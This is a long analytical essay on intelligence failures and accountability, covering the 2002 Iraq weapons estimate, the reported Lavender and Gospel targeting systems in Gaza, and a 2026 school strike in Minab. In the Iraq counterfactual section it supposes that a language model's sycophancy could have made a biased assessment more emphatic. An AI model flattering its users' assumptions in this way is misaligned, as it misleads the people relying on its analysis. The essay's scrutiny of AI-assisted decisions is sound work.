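In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies told President George W. Bush and Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. Analysts made these mistakes without AI, so the case gives a baseline for how far people alone can distort an assessment and pass on the blame for it.

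The assessment was a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative report that the intelligence agencies write together. The fullest account of how it went wrong is the *Case Study* (2005) by the WMD Commission, which was appointed by President Bush and led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman.

### What the agencies concluded

The declassified summary of the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) opens with the judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The agencies put the chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 tonnes but admitted they had "little specific information" about it. Most of them thought Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme and could probably build a bomb by 2007 to 2009. They had high confidence in the chemical and biological judgements and moderate confidence in the nuclear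 one.

The analysts were much less sure of Saddam Hussein's intentions than of his weapons. They had low confidence in their ability to tell when he would use them, and thought that for now he was avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States. The estimate therefore gave weaker support for an urgent war than its list of weapons suggested.

Senator Richard Durbin requested the estimate on 9 September and wanted it within three weeks. An estimate on such a subject normally takes several months. Agency representatives settled the text in one long meeting, and the committee of nuclear experts that often advises on such questions never met to discuss the main technical dispute.

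### Curveball

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. He claimed that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants that could evade inspectors. German intelligence questioned him and passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the part of the US Defense Intelligence Agency that handled human sources. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the service sent out almost 100 reports on his claims.

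Defense HUMINT regarded itself as a "conduit" and left the analysts who read its reports to decide whether the source was truthful. The analysts could tell that his story was consistent and technically possible, but they could not establish that he had been where he claimed to be. The Germans would not let the Americans question him and said one reason was that he spoke no English. An American officer who met him in May 2000, for a medical check on his story, found that he spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover.

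Satellite pictures also contradicted him, showing a wall across the route that he said the mobile plants used at one site. Analysts guessed that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites. United Nations inspectors had searched for such plants for years without success, and the CIA, in a clear case of confirmation bias, took this as a sign that the plants were "well hidden".

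The agencies' language grew firmer over two years, as the WMD Commission's quotations show:

| Date | Wording on biological weapons |
|---|---|
| December 2000 | A single source "suggests" production, which the agencies "cannot confirm" |
| October 2001 | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
| September 2002 | "We know" that Iraq has mobile production units (CIA Director George Tenet, to senators) |
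| October 2002 | Iraq "has" biological weapons, with high confidence |

The new evidence on mobile plants consisted of Curveball's reports and one report each from three other people. One had links to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. Defense HUMINT warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it did not recall his report or attach the warning to it, and by July analysts were using it again. Another retracted his story in 2003. The estimate attributed the claim to multiple sources, and readers could not tell that nearly all the evidence came from Curveball.

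The mistake then spread from biological to chemical weapons. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think Iraq had little of a chemical programme, until Curveball's reports pushed them the other way. They reasoned that if Iraq was hiding biological weapons, it was probably hiding chemical ones too. The commission uses the term "layering" for building one judgement on another without carrying the doubt forward. Suppose an analyst is 80 percent sure that Iraq has biological weapons, and thinks a country that has them is 80 percent likely to have chemical weapons. That argument alone supports only 64 percent confidence that Iraq has chemical weapons, and even less confidence in any further judgement built on that one.

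By late 2002 some CIA officers strongly doubted Curveball. A German representative told a senior CIA officer over lunch that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator, but that the German service would deny this in public. At a meeting on 19 December, one of that officer's subordinates argued that the CIA should not rely on Curveball, and a weapons analyst argued just as forcefully that it should. An aide to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, had called the meeting. The aide deferred to the analyst and wrote a summary that played down the objections. On 27 January 2003 the CIA's office in Germany warned headquarters that no one had been able to verify Curveball's story.

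Nine days later Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile plants to the UN Security Council. The National Security Archive notes that both major American investigations traced his claim about biological weapons mainly to Curveball. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004, after travel records showed that he had been abroad during a fatal accident he claimed to have witnessed at one of the plants.

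### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought Iraq wanted them as rotors for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the form needed for a bomb. Specialists at the Department of Energy, which has the government's main expertise on nuclear technology, thought the tubes were casings for an 81-millimetre artillery rocket.

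This was largely a question of fact that people could have checked. Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 that it made its 81-millimetre rockets from the same alloy. The tubes it was now ordering matched the old ones exactly, including their wall thickness. The Department of Energy had circulated the measurements in August 2001. Yet in September 2002 the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, called rocket use "highly unlikely". Its two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket.

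The CIA drew confidence from the Army centre's opinion. When a CIA officer proposed obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. The estimate also treated a price of $17.50 a tube as high enough to suggest a nuclear purpose, although an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for a less exacting version.

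Two departments dissented. The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme, citing other purchases and reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. The most specific of those reports, about Niger, rested on forged documents. The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted Energy's technical view of the tubes and found no "compelling case" that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme.

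The phrase "most agencies" hid how odd this agreement was. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency told the commission that without the tubes they would not have concluded that Iraq was restarting its programme. The Department of Energy reached the same conclusion from the other evidence, which those two agencies had found insufficient. One of its analysts said no one had applied pressure but admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say the opposite. That sounds a lot like self-censorship, though the commission did not count it as politicization.

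### What the public version left out

One week before Congress was to vote on the use of force, the CIA released *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), a public paper based on the same material. The classified version began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes. The public version dropped "We judge that", which presented an opinion as fact. It stated that all experts agreed the tubes could be used in centrifuges and that "some" thought they were probably for conventional weapons, but did not reveal that the doubters included the government's own centrifuge specialists. It also left out the agencies' admission that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes.

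The order of events helps explain the omissions. The White House had requested a public paper in May 2002, months before anyone requested the estimate. In *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, Prados points to a draft from July. Officials later tried to make the two texts agree and dropped phrases such as "we assess". The WMD Commission treats this as a fault of procedure, while Prados sees evidence of a publicity campaign that began before the intelligence findings. Careless editing could produce the same result as deliberate editing, but these edits removed doubts and left the alarming claims in place.

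Members of Congress could have read the dissents in the classified version. It reached them only three days before the expected vote, according to *Prewar Iraq Intelligence* (Rockefeller, 2008), a speech by the Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee.

### What the inquiries found

The Senate committee's first report, in July 2004, concluded that most of the key judgements were overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence, and blamed "group think" for leading analysts to treat ambiguous evidence as conclusive (CNN, 2004). The committee found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgements about weapons. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* that the committee's Democrats had a "major disagreement" with the Republicans on this point.

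Lord Butler's review of British intelligence came out the same month. It found no deliberate distortion but concluded that the government's public dossier of September 2002 had relied on the intelligence more heavily than was justified. The WMD Commission reported in March 2005 that the American agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgements. It also found no politicization. Every analyst it questioned denied having changed a judgement under political pressure, though some described managers who rewarded agreement with the accepted view and discouraged dissent.

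These findings depended partly on what each inquiry was free to examine. The order that created the WMD Commission did not authorise it to investigate how leaders had used the intelligence. The Senate Intelligence Committee put off that subject until after the 2004 election, and the White House refused to let it see the President's Daily Briefs. According to the committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), this refusal prevented it from fully determining what policymakers had received.

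The committee finally compared leaders' speeches with the intelligence in June 2008. Rockefeller acknowledged that many of the statements matched what the agencies mistakenly believed. Other statements went beyond the intelligence. Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney had indicated that Saddam Hussein was prepared to give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists, which the available intelligence contradicted. Officials had also repeatedly left out dissents and gaps in knowledge. The committee adopted its final reports by ten votes to five.

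Sir John Chilcot's British inquiry found in 2016 that Prime Minister Tony Blair had presented the threat from Iraq with a certainty that the intelligence did not justify, and that flawed assessments had not been challenged when they should have been. It found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the text of the dossier on Iraq's weapons.

### Honest error or political pressure

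The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006) that political pressure does not explain why analysts wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war, such as France and Germany, believed the same thing, and American analysts had suspected it under President Clinton. Saddam Hussein had hidden weapons before and obstructed inspectors, so the inference was reasonable. Jervis thought better methods would have made analysts less certain but would probably not have led them to the truth. He also observed that officials pushed hardest for a link between Iraq and al-Qaeda, and that the CIA largely resisted this pressure.

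Paul Pillar, the senior American intelligence officer for the Middle East at the time, argued in *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* (2006) that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made. The inquiries had asked analysts whether anyone had pressured them. Pillar objected that this would catch only the crudest interference, and that few analysts would admit to giving in to pressure, which is more shameful than an ordinary mistake. Like Curlee, he thought that pressure could influence analysts without an order.

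The WMD Commission's evidence complicates Pillar's position. According to the commission, the officer holding his post described a "zeitgeist" of official concern about Iraq's weapons but said it had not dictated the agencies' view. He also said he did not see how analysts could have reached a different one. Pillar could consistently hold that the estimate was an honest mistake and its public use dishonest, but it is harder to argue from his testimony that pressure caused the mistake.

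In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), Joshua Rovner argues that the White House needed the agencies' public support to overcome doubts about the war, and that this need turned hedged estimates into confident ones. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) was more cautious, saying that the sudden shift in 2002 "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence.

The two sides partly explain different things. Jervis better explains why analysts believed in the weapons. The timing of the wording on biological weapons also supports his account, since it had already become more definite by October 2001, before the public campaign for war. Rovner better explains why the agencies did not reconsider when UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found nothing, or when the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that the tubes were for rockets. Jervis himself accepted that the political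 atmosphere discouraged critical analysis and encouraged too much certainty.

### Who answered for it

In 2008 Arms Control Today's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* noted that the administration had blamed its false statements on faulty intelligence, and on the 2002 estimate in particular. But Cheney had publicly declared that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons before the estimate was finished, and Congress, not the administration, had asked for it. The estimate mattered more to legislators. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned* reported that Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the Senate committee in 2004, acknowledged that Congress might not have authorised force if it had received correct information.

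Bush said in December 2005, a year after winning re-election, that he was responsible for the decision to go to war. Blair also won another election in 2005. He accepted full responsibility in 2016, nine years after leaving office, when Chilcot reported. Accepting responsibility did little harm to either man, as Thompson would have expected. Powell called his UN speech a blot on his record.

Tenet resigned in June 2004, citing personal reasons, and received the Presidential Medal of Freedom six months later. John Scarlett, who had overseen the drafting of the British dossier, became head of the Secret Intelligence Service, and Butler's review recommended that he keep the appointment. The WMD Commission named three organisations for possible restructuring, including the Army centre and Defense HUMINT, but said it had no authority to blame individuals.

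The people who suffered clear professional consequences were two CIA analysts who wanted to correct the record. One concluded in 2003 that Curveball was lying. His office director accused him of "making waves", and he later had to leave the unit. The other pressed for a reassessment of Iraq's chemical weapons and also had to leave. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) criticised the commission for putting their story deep in its report while treating the leaders who ordered and presented the claims as "passive victims".

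### A counterfactual: the Iraq file with a machine reader

What follows is a thought experiment. The closest published attempt is The Cipher Brief's *What AI Can - and Can't - Do for US Intelligence*, an opinion article from the war's twentieth anniversary, which argues that AI could have kept old information in view, exposed layering and identified vehicles more accurately. It did not test these claims on the documents. A test with a current language model would be hard to trust, because the model's training text includes the findings of the inquiries. A fair test would need a model trained only on material from before October 2002 and access to a file that is still largely secret.

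A machine could have helped most with the question of the tubes. A search program could have matched the dimensions of the intercepted tubes with those in the Energy Department's August 2001 report and shown the match to the Army's analysts. If they had then withdrawn their opinion, the CIA would have lost important support for its view. But the program could not have made anyone accept the match, and the CIA already knew that rockets were a possible explanation and had dismissed it as a cover story.

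Software could also have grouped Curveball's reports under one source and attached the warning about the fabricator to his old report. Neither task requires a language model. However, CIA reports often did not show whether they came from the same person, because the officers who ran sources protected the sources' identities. Without that information, a program would have received many reports that agreed with one another, and might well have rated the conclusions as more certain than the analysts did.

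Within seconds, a program could have compared the classified estimate with the public paper and listed every dissent and qualification the paper left out. A legislator with both texts could have used that list before voting. The officials who prepared the paper did not need it, since they had the classified text in front of them.

A language model could readily have suggested that the inspectors found nothing because there was nothing to find. The WMD Commission says analysts seem never to have considered this explanation for the mobile plants. After the war Congress passed a law that led to common analytic standards, and agencies now have AI tools for testing alternative explanations. But in 2002 somebody would have had to ask the model for one. The Cipher Brief points out that the estimate addressed what evidence there was that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, when a better question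 would have been how confident the agencies were. A model given the original question would have assembled much the same case, and sycophancy might have made it more emphatic.

AI analysis would probably have missed Curveball's lies. His account was detailed and technically sound, and the strongest reasons for doubt came up in conversation. The commission found that criticism of him grew milder when officers put it in writing and as it moved up the CIA. A system that read only the written file would therefore have received the milder criticism. Image recognition would have had a similar problem, because analysts had treated certain trucks as a sign of chemical weapons, and a program trained on their labels would have flagged more of the same trucks.

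Better records might have improved accountability more than accuracy. A senior CIA officer said he crossed Curveball's claims out of a draft of Powell's speech, warned McLaughlin in person, and raised the problem with Tenet by telephone the night before the speech. McLaughlin remembered no such warning, and Tenet denied discussing Curveball with the officer. A system that preserved every draft and comment could have shown whether the officer crossed out the passages and who saw them, but it would not have recorded the telephone call.

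## Machine-generated target lists in Gaza

In the autumn of 2023, some Israeli intelligence officers say, they decided dozens of times a day whether a particular man in Gaza was a militant whom the air force could kill. Each decision was a small intelligence assessment, because the commander who approved the strike could not see for himself who the man was. The agencies that wrote the 2002 estimate on Iraq, by comparison, had about three weeks to settle a handful of questions. Software did much of the work in Gaza, but the Israeli military and officers who served in it disagree about how much it did and how carefully anyone checked it.

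The war began after 7 October 2023, when fighters led by Hamas, the Islamist group that governed Gaza, killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had one program, Lavender, that helped find people to target and another, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), that helped find buildings. Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, reproduces most of the article. Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war.

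### How Lavender scored people

According to the officers, Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Developers supplied data on known militants, and the program looked for people with similar characteristics. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, does not mention Lavender by name but lists characteristics that such a system could use, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

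In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their legal and technical study of Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) describe its method as positive-unlabelled learning. An ordinary classifier learns from examples of both groups it has to tell apart. Lavender's developers had data on some confirmed militants and a large population of unknown status, so the score measured how closely a person resembled the confirmed militants. A man with a score of 80 did not necessarily have an 80 percent chance of being a militant. Without a list of confirmed civilians, the army could find out how often the program was wrong only by having people check some of its results.

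Many civilians resembled militants in the data. Officers said Lavender wrongly flagged police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. In wartime, people move house and swap phones constantly. One source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If he is right, some errors arose because people labelled the data too loosely.

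Lavender ranked people by score, and humans chose the score at which a person became a target. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a similar system and said his team set the threshold. An officer whom Abraham calls B. said that during the war the army attacked at a lower threshold on days when it had run out of targets. He said the list held 37,000 people at its peak.

### How the Gospel proposed buildings

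The IDF (2024), in an explanation of the two programs that it updated in October 2026, describes the Gospel as a tool that combines large datasets and suggests buildings and other objects for an analyst to research. The army first used it in operations in 2021. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation based on accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, reported that the Gospel's suggestions included the family homes of suspected militants. The file on each home gave the number of civilians an attack would probably kill. When commanders issued a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", officers could strike any target whose file showed five or fewer probable civilian deaths.

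Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that in 2021 the new system produced 100 a day. A member of the division that prepared the targets said he worked from a checklist, had no time to study each target, and was judged on how many he produced. American advisers who graded hamlets in Vietnam were also judged by a number they could raise themselves.

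The daily averages below follow from the totals that +972 Magazine reports.

| Israeli operation in Gaza | Days | Targets attacked | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | About 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

Intelligence sources said that the Israeli air force ran out of worthwhile targets in 2014 and 2021, when it was striking 100 to 200 a day. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023. It also reports the military's claim that the AI system, called the Gospel, reduced civilian casualties.

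The faster pace was partly due to looser rules. Of the 2,687 targets bombed in the first five days, 1,329 were "power targets", the army's term for high-rises and public buildings. Sources who had worked on such strikes in earlier operations said the real purpose was to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. One former intelligence official said Hamas had something in every building, so anyone who wanted to justify destroying a tower could find a reason. A program could find those reasons faster, but commanders had already decided that a small Hamas presence was enough to justify a strike.

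### From a score to an air strike

In earlier wars, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior militants. An officer first had to cross-check the evidence of the man's role, find his address and establish when he was there. After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever his rank. It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it turned to Lavender to find them.

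About two weeks into the war, Abraham reports, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and judged that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. The remaining check was that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, enough time to listen for a man's voice.

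A tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a man marked as a target entered his family's home. The air force then used unguided bombs against junior militants, because these bombs were cheaper and could bring down the whole building. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. It sometimes permitted more than 100 for a senior commander.

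The officers disagree about how long this lasted. One remembered a limit of 20 civilians for most of his service. B. said the limit was 15 in the first week, dropped to five and later rose again. Another, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two, mainly to save bombs. E.'s account is hard to reconcile with the approval of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, since the bombing would have ended at about the same time. The investigation is therefore better evidence of how officers handled a marked name than of how many strikes they carried out in this way.

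### What the reported numbers imply

If Lavender marked 37,000 people and was wrong about 10 percent of them, it wrongly marked 3,700. This estimate, based on reported numbers, is not a count of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. It could also be too low. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known militants less closely, so the error rate probably rose as the list grew. The sample check also measured links to Hamas, and if the checkers used the same loose definition as the training data, they would have counted a civil defence worker as correctly marked.

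The list also seems too long compared with Israel's estimate, reported by +972 Magazine, that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. A list of 37,000 that was 90 percent accurate would contain 33,300 militants. Members of Islamic Jihad may account for the difference, or the list may have been less accurate at its peak than when the army tested it.

Spending twenty seconds on each of 37,000 people would take one officer about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. If analysts had spent an hour on each person, a figure used here only for illustration, the work would have taken 37,000 hours, which 300 analysts could have finished in 16 working days. Kochavi said the targets division had hundreds of officers and soldiers. A proper check would have slowed the bombing considerably, but it was not obviously impossible.

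Accuracy was only part of the problem. One officer gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians, most of them women and children. If the air force bombed 100 such houses and Lavender had misidentified ten of the men as militants, the strikes would kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians. With a perfect list, they would kill 100 militants and 1,000 civilians. Nearly all the civilian deaths would result from the human decision to bomb men at home with their families.

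### The military's denial

The IDF rejects this account. In a statement to the Guardian, which also published the officers' claims, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of people eligible for attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's own further restrictions. It said it assesses the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target, and does not strike when the harm would be excessive. It also said most of its munitions were precision-guided, and it rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It accused Hamas of using civilians as human shields.

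According to the longer explanation on the IDF's website, an authorised intelligence officer must also approve the analyst's work, and a separate operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF says that neither program can be the sole basis for choosing a target, however accurate it is, and that both make errors less likely by giving analysts easier access to relevant information.

Much of this describes what the rules require, while the officers describe what they did, so both accounts could be partly true. The accounts of the software are harder to reconcile. The Unit 8200 lecture described a program that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, which means it predicted who was a militant. UPI (2024) also questioned the distinction between a database of militants and a target list, since Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target. There is less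 disagreement about volume. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The officers' testimony is also limited, because six people cannot describe a whole army and their anonymity prevents outsiders from checking what each was in a position to know. But some of them defended the practice, and several admitted to conduct that could expose them to prosecution, which makes them less likely to have invented their accounts. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully test the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection. The IDF could allow a partial test by publishing how often analysts rejected people Lavender had flagged and how long each review took.

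### What later reporting and research added

The largest addition is the documentary *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor say they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers. Some of the testimony had already appeared in Abraham's earlier reports, so only part of the evidence is new. Abraham and Szor also change the accusation, arguing that the killing of civilians was intentional and that the militant in the house was often incidental. If they are right, it is too generous to say the officers trusted a machine too much.

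Academic work has mostly analysed the original claims without testing them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) uses the 10 percent error rate in arguing that Lavender lets operators defer to it and leaves little room for challenge. Woodcock and Rehak conclude that using Lavender violates the law of armed conflict, but their description of its data relies on journalism. Many of the later papers depend on the same few officers, so a reader could mistake a large number of publications for a large number of sources, as with Curveball's reports. Curveball lied, but nobody has shown that these officers did.

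Human Rights Watch (2024) drew separate evidence from data that the Israeli military had posted online, apparently by mistake. The data concerned a different tool, which used phone signals to estimate how many civilians remained in an area. Any limit on civilian deaths depends on an accurate count of civilians, but Human Rights Watch warned that these estimates could lead commanders to believe an area was empty when it was not, because Israel had cut the power and people could not charge their phones.

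In January 2026, Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a death toll of around 70,000 in Gaza, after routinely disputing the Gaza Health Ministry's figures (Ben Daniel, 2026, *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*). The total does not show how many people died because Lavender had marked them.

### Who wanted more targets

Ben Daniel retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting held about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why not 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. Netanyahu reportedly said, "I don't care about targets," and told him to bring down buildings.

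Ben Daniel argues that AI then supplied the missing targets and made mass bombing look legal, and that Israel could not have killed on this scale without it. The story is better evidence that AI made the bombing look legal than that the killing depended on it. A prime minister who did not care about targets might have ordered much of the same bombing without a list. Halevi's answer suggests that the army did care about targets, and a program that could produce thousands of names would have removed his objection.

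This is close to politicization. Leaders wanted more strikes, and B. said that superiors shouted at his unit for more targets. When the unit lowered the threshold, it classified more people as militants without having learned anything new about them. The analysts who wrote the Iraq estimate had to argue for a firmer conclusion, and some colleagues dissented. The unit could change its threshold without making an argument about any particular man, so colleagues had no individual judgement to dispute.

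Some decisions were made far down the ranks. One officer said he added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. The limits on civilian deaths came from higher up, and one officer said the army's international law department had never before approved such a high limit so broadly. For comparison, an American general who helped run the campaign against Islamic State said he had needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

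### Whether a 20-second check is a decision

A reviewer makes a real decision if what he examines could give him a relevant reason to say no. B. could reject a target after hearing a woman's voice. This would catch the mistake if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his son or brother, which B. said was a common error. B. judged whether the person was male but accepted Lavender's classification of him as a militant. He described himself as having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

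The IDF's further approvals would help only if someone at a later stage rechecked the man's identity. The lawyer who assesses the expected civilian deaths and the commander who weighs them against the military advantage may both assume that the target is a militant, so three people could approve a strike based on one unchecked score.

Automation bias partly explains the short reviews. B. said officers checked more at first and stopped because the program was usually right. But the sources said the army also told officers they did not need to check, which makes the short review a policy as well as a habit. Training officers to be more sceptical would not have given them more time to check.

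B. also said that the program made approval emotionally easier: "The machine did it coldly." He considered this an advantage because everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October, and he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier grieving for a friend. The argument deserves some weight, since angry people do choose targets badly. It is weaker, though, because people still set the limits on civilian deaths, in an atmosphere that several of the officers described as vengeful.

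### Command responsibility

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires those who plan or approve attacks to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. They must also cancel an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Israel has not joined the treaty but accepts that the main rules on distinguishing civilians, taking precautions and proportionality bind it as customary law. Lavender's threshold was in effect a numerical limit on how much doubt the army would tolerate.

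A commander can be criminally responsible for unlawful attacks he orders. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, he can also be responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

The doctrine of command responsibility has a weakness where software is involved, because it requires a human subordinate who committed a crime. Suppose an officer approves a strike on a baker marked by Lavender because he sincerely believes the man is a militant. The officer may lack the intent that most war crimes require. If he has committed no crime, his commander cannot be responsible for failing to prevent one. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness can substitute for intent.

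The commander's own decisions are a better place to look for responsibility. If the officers' account is accurate, someone senior knew that about one in ten people had been marked wrongly and still removed the requirement to examine the evidence. That person would have to explain why a longer check was not feasible. Whoever set the permitted number of civilian deaths would have to explain how one number could be proportionate for thousands of different men. Ben Daniel objects that judging attacks one at a time, as the law does, misses the overall result. But a court could also examine the decision to set a threshold or a fixed limit.

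Matthias's responsibility gap exists only if nobody foresaw or controlled what the machine did. Nobody could predict which men Lavender would misclassify, and perhaps nobody could explain afterwards why a particular man had received his score. However, the army had reportedly measured how often Lavender was wrong, and it could have raised the threshold, restored the old checks or stopped bombing homes. Commanders who knew the error rate and could change the procedure are much like Sparrow's artillery officer, who accepts that some shells will miss their target and is responsible for them. Criminal law may leave a narrow gap when officers make honest mistakes, but that gap also exists when no software is involved.

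Enforcement is a much larger problem. The Military Advocate General decides whether to open criminal investigations in the Israeli army, and the department that reportedly approved the limits on civilian deaths is part of the Advocate General's own corps. In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The allegations mainly concerned starvation and the denial of aid, however, and the court has no police force. A United Nations commission has accused Israel of genocide, which Israel denies, but the commission cannot punish anyone. Halevi and the commander of Unit 8200 resigned, but over the failure to prevent the attack of 7 October.

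The Israeli army has sometimes identified those responsible quickly. In April 2024 its drones killed seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen, most of them foreigners, and several of their governments demanded an explanation. Within four days the army had established who approved the strikes, dismissed two officers and reprimanded three higher-ranking commanders.

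## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in the southern province of Hormozgan. Classes were under way. American military records still described the building as part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's ideological armed force, although it had been a school for years. People had made this error long before the war, and an AI-assisted planning system passed it on, whereas in Gaza software reportedly scored people as likely militants.

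The missiles were Tomahawks, which American ships and submarines fire at targets on land. The governor of Hormozgan said the attack happened at about 10:45, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Some accounts mention two missiles, but Associated Press reporters who reconstructed the attack from video, human rights reports and interviews could not establish how many munitions hit the school, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in July.

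### The death toll

Nobody has published an agreed list of the dead. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) and The Philadelphia Inquirer gave early totals in March. In July, 25 Democratic senators cited figures from press reports in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026) gave another count in September. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, and AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* give Iranian state media's figure in different forms. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports the final count by the prosecutor in Minab.

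| Who gave the figure | Children | Total killed |
|---|---|---|
| OPB, March | Not stated | At least 165 |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer, March | "Scores" | At least 175 |
| Senators' letter, July | About 120 | At least 175 |
| Torpey, September | At least 123 | More than 150 |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 168 | 182 |
| Iranian state media, in AP | Most of the total | 168 |
| Minab prosecutor, in Crust News | 120 | 156 |

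CNN and AP evidently disagree about whether 168 is the number of children killed or the total number of deaths. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported about 180 deaths, which may be a rounded version of the larger state media total.

The prosecutor's count of 156 is the most detailed: 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Many reports call it a girls' school, but more boys than girls died there. A United Nations inquiry seems to have reached the same total. According to AP, it found at least 178 civilian deaths in two American strikes, 22 of them in the town of Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab. Iran's government has used the attack politically, so its officials' figures warrant some caution. But the prosecutor's count is lower than the one in state media,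 so it probably wasn't deliberately inflated.

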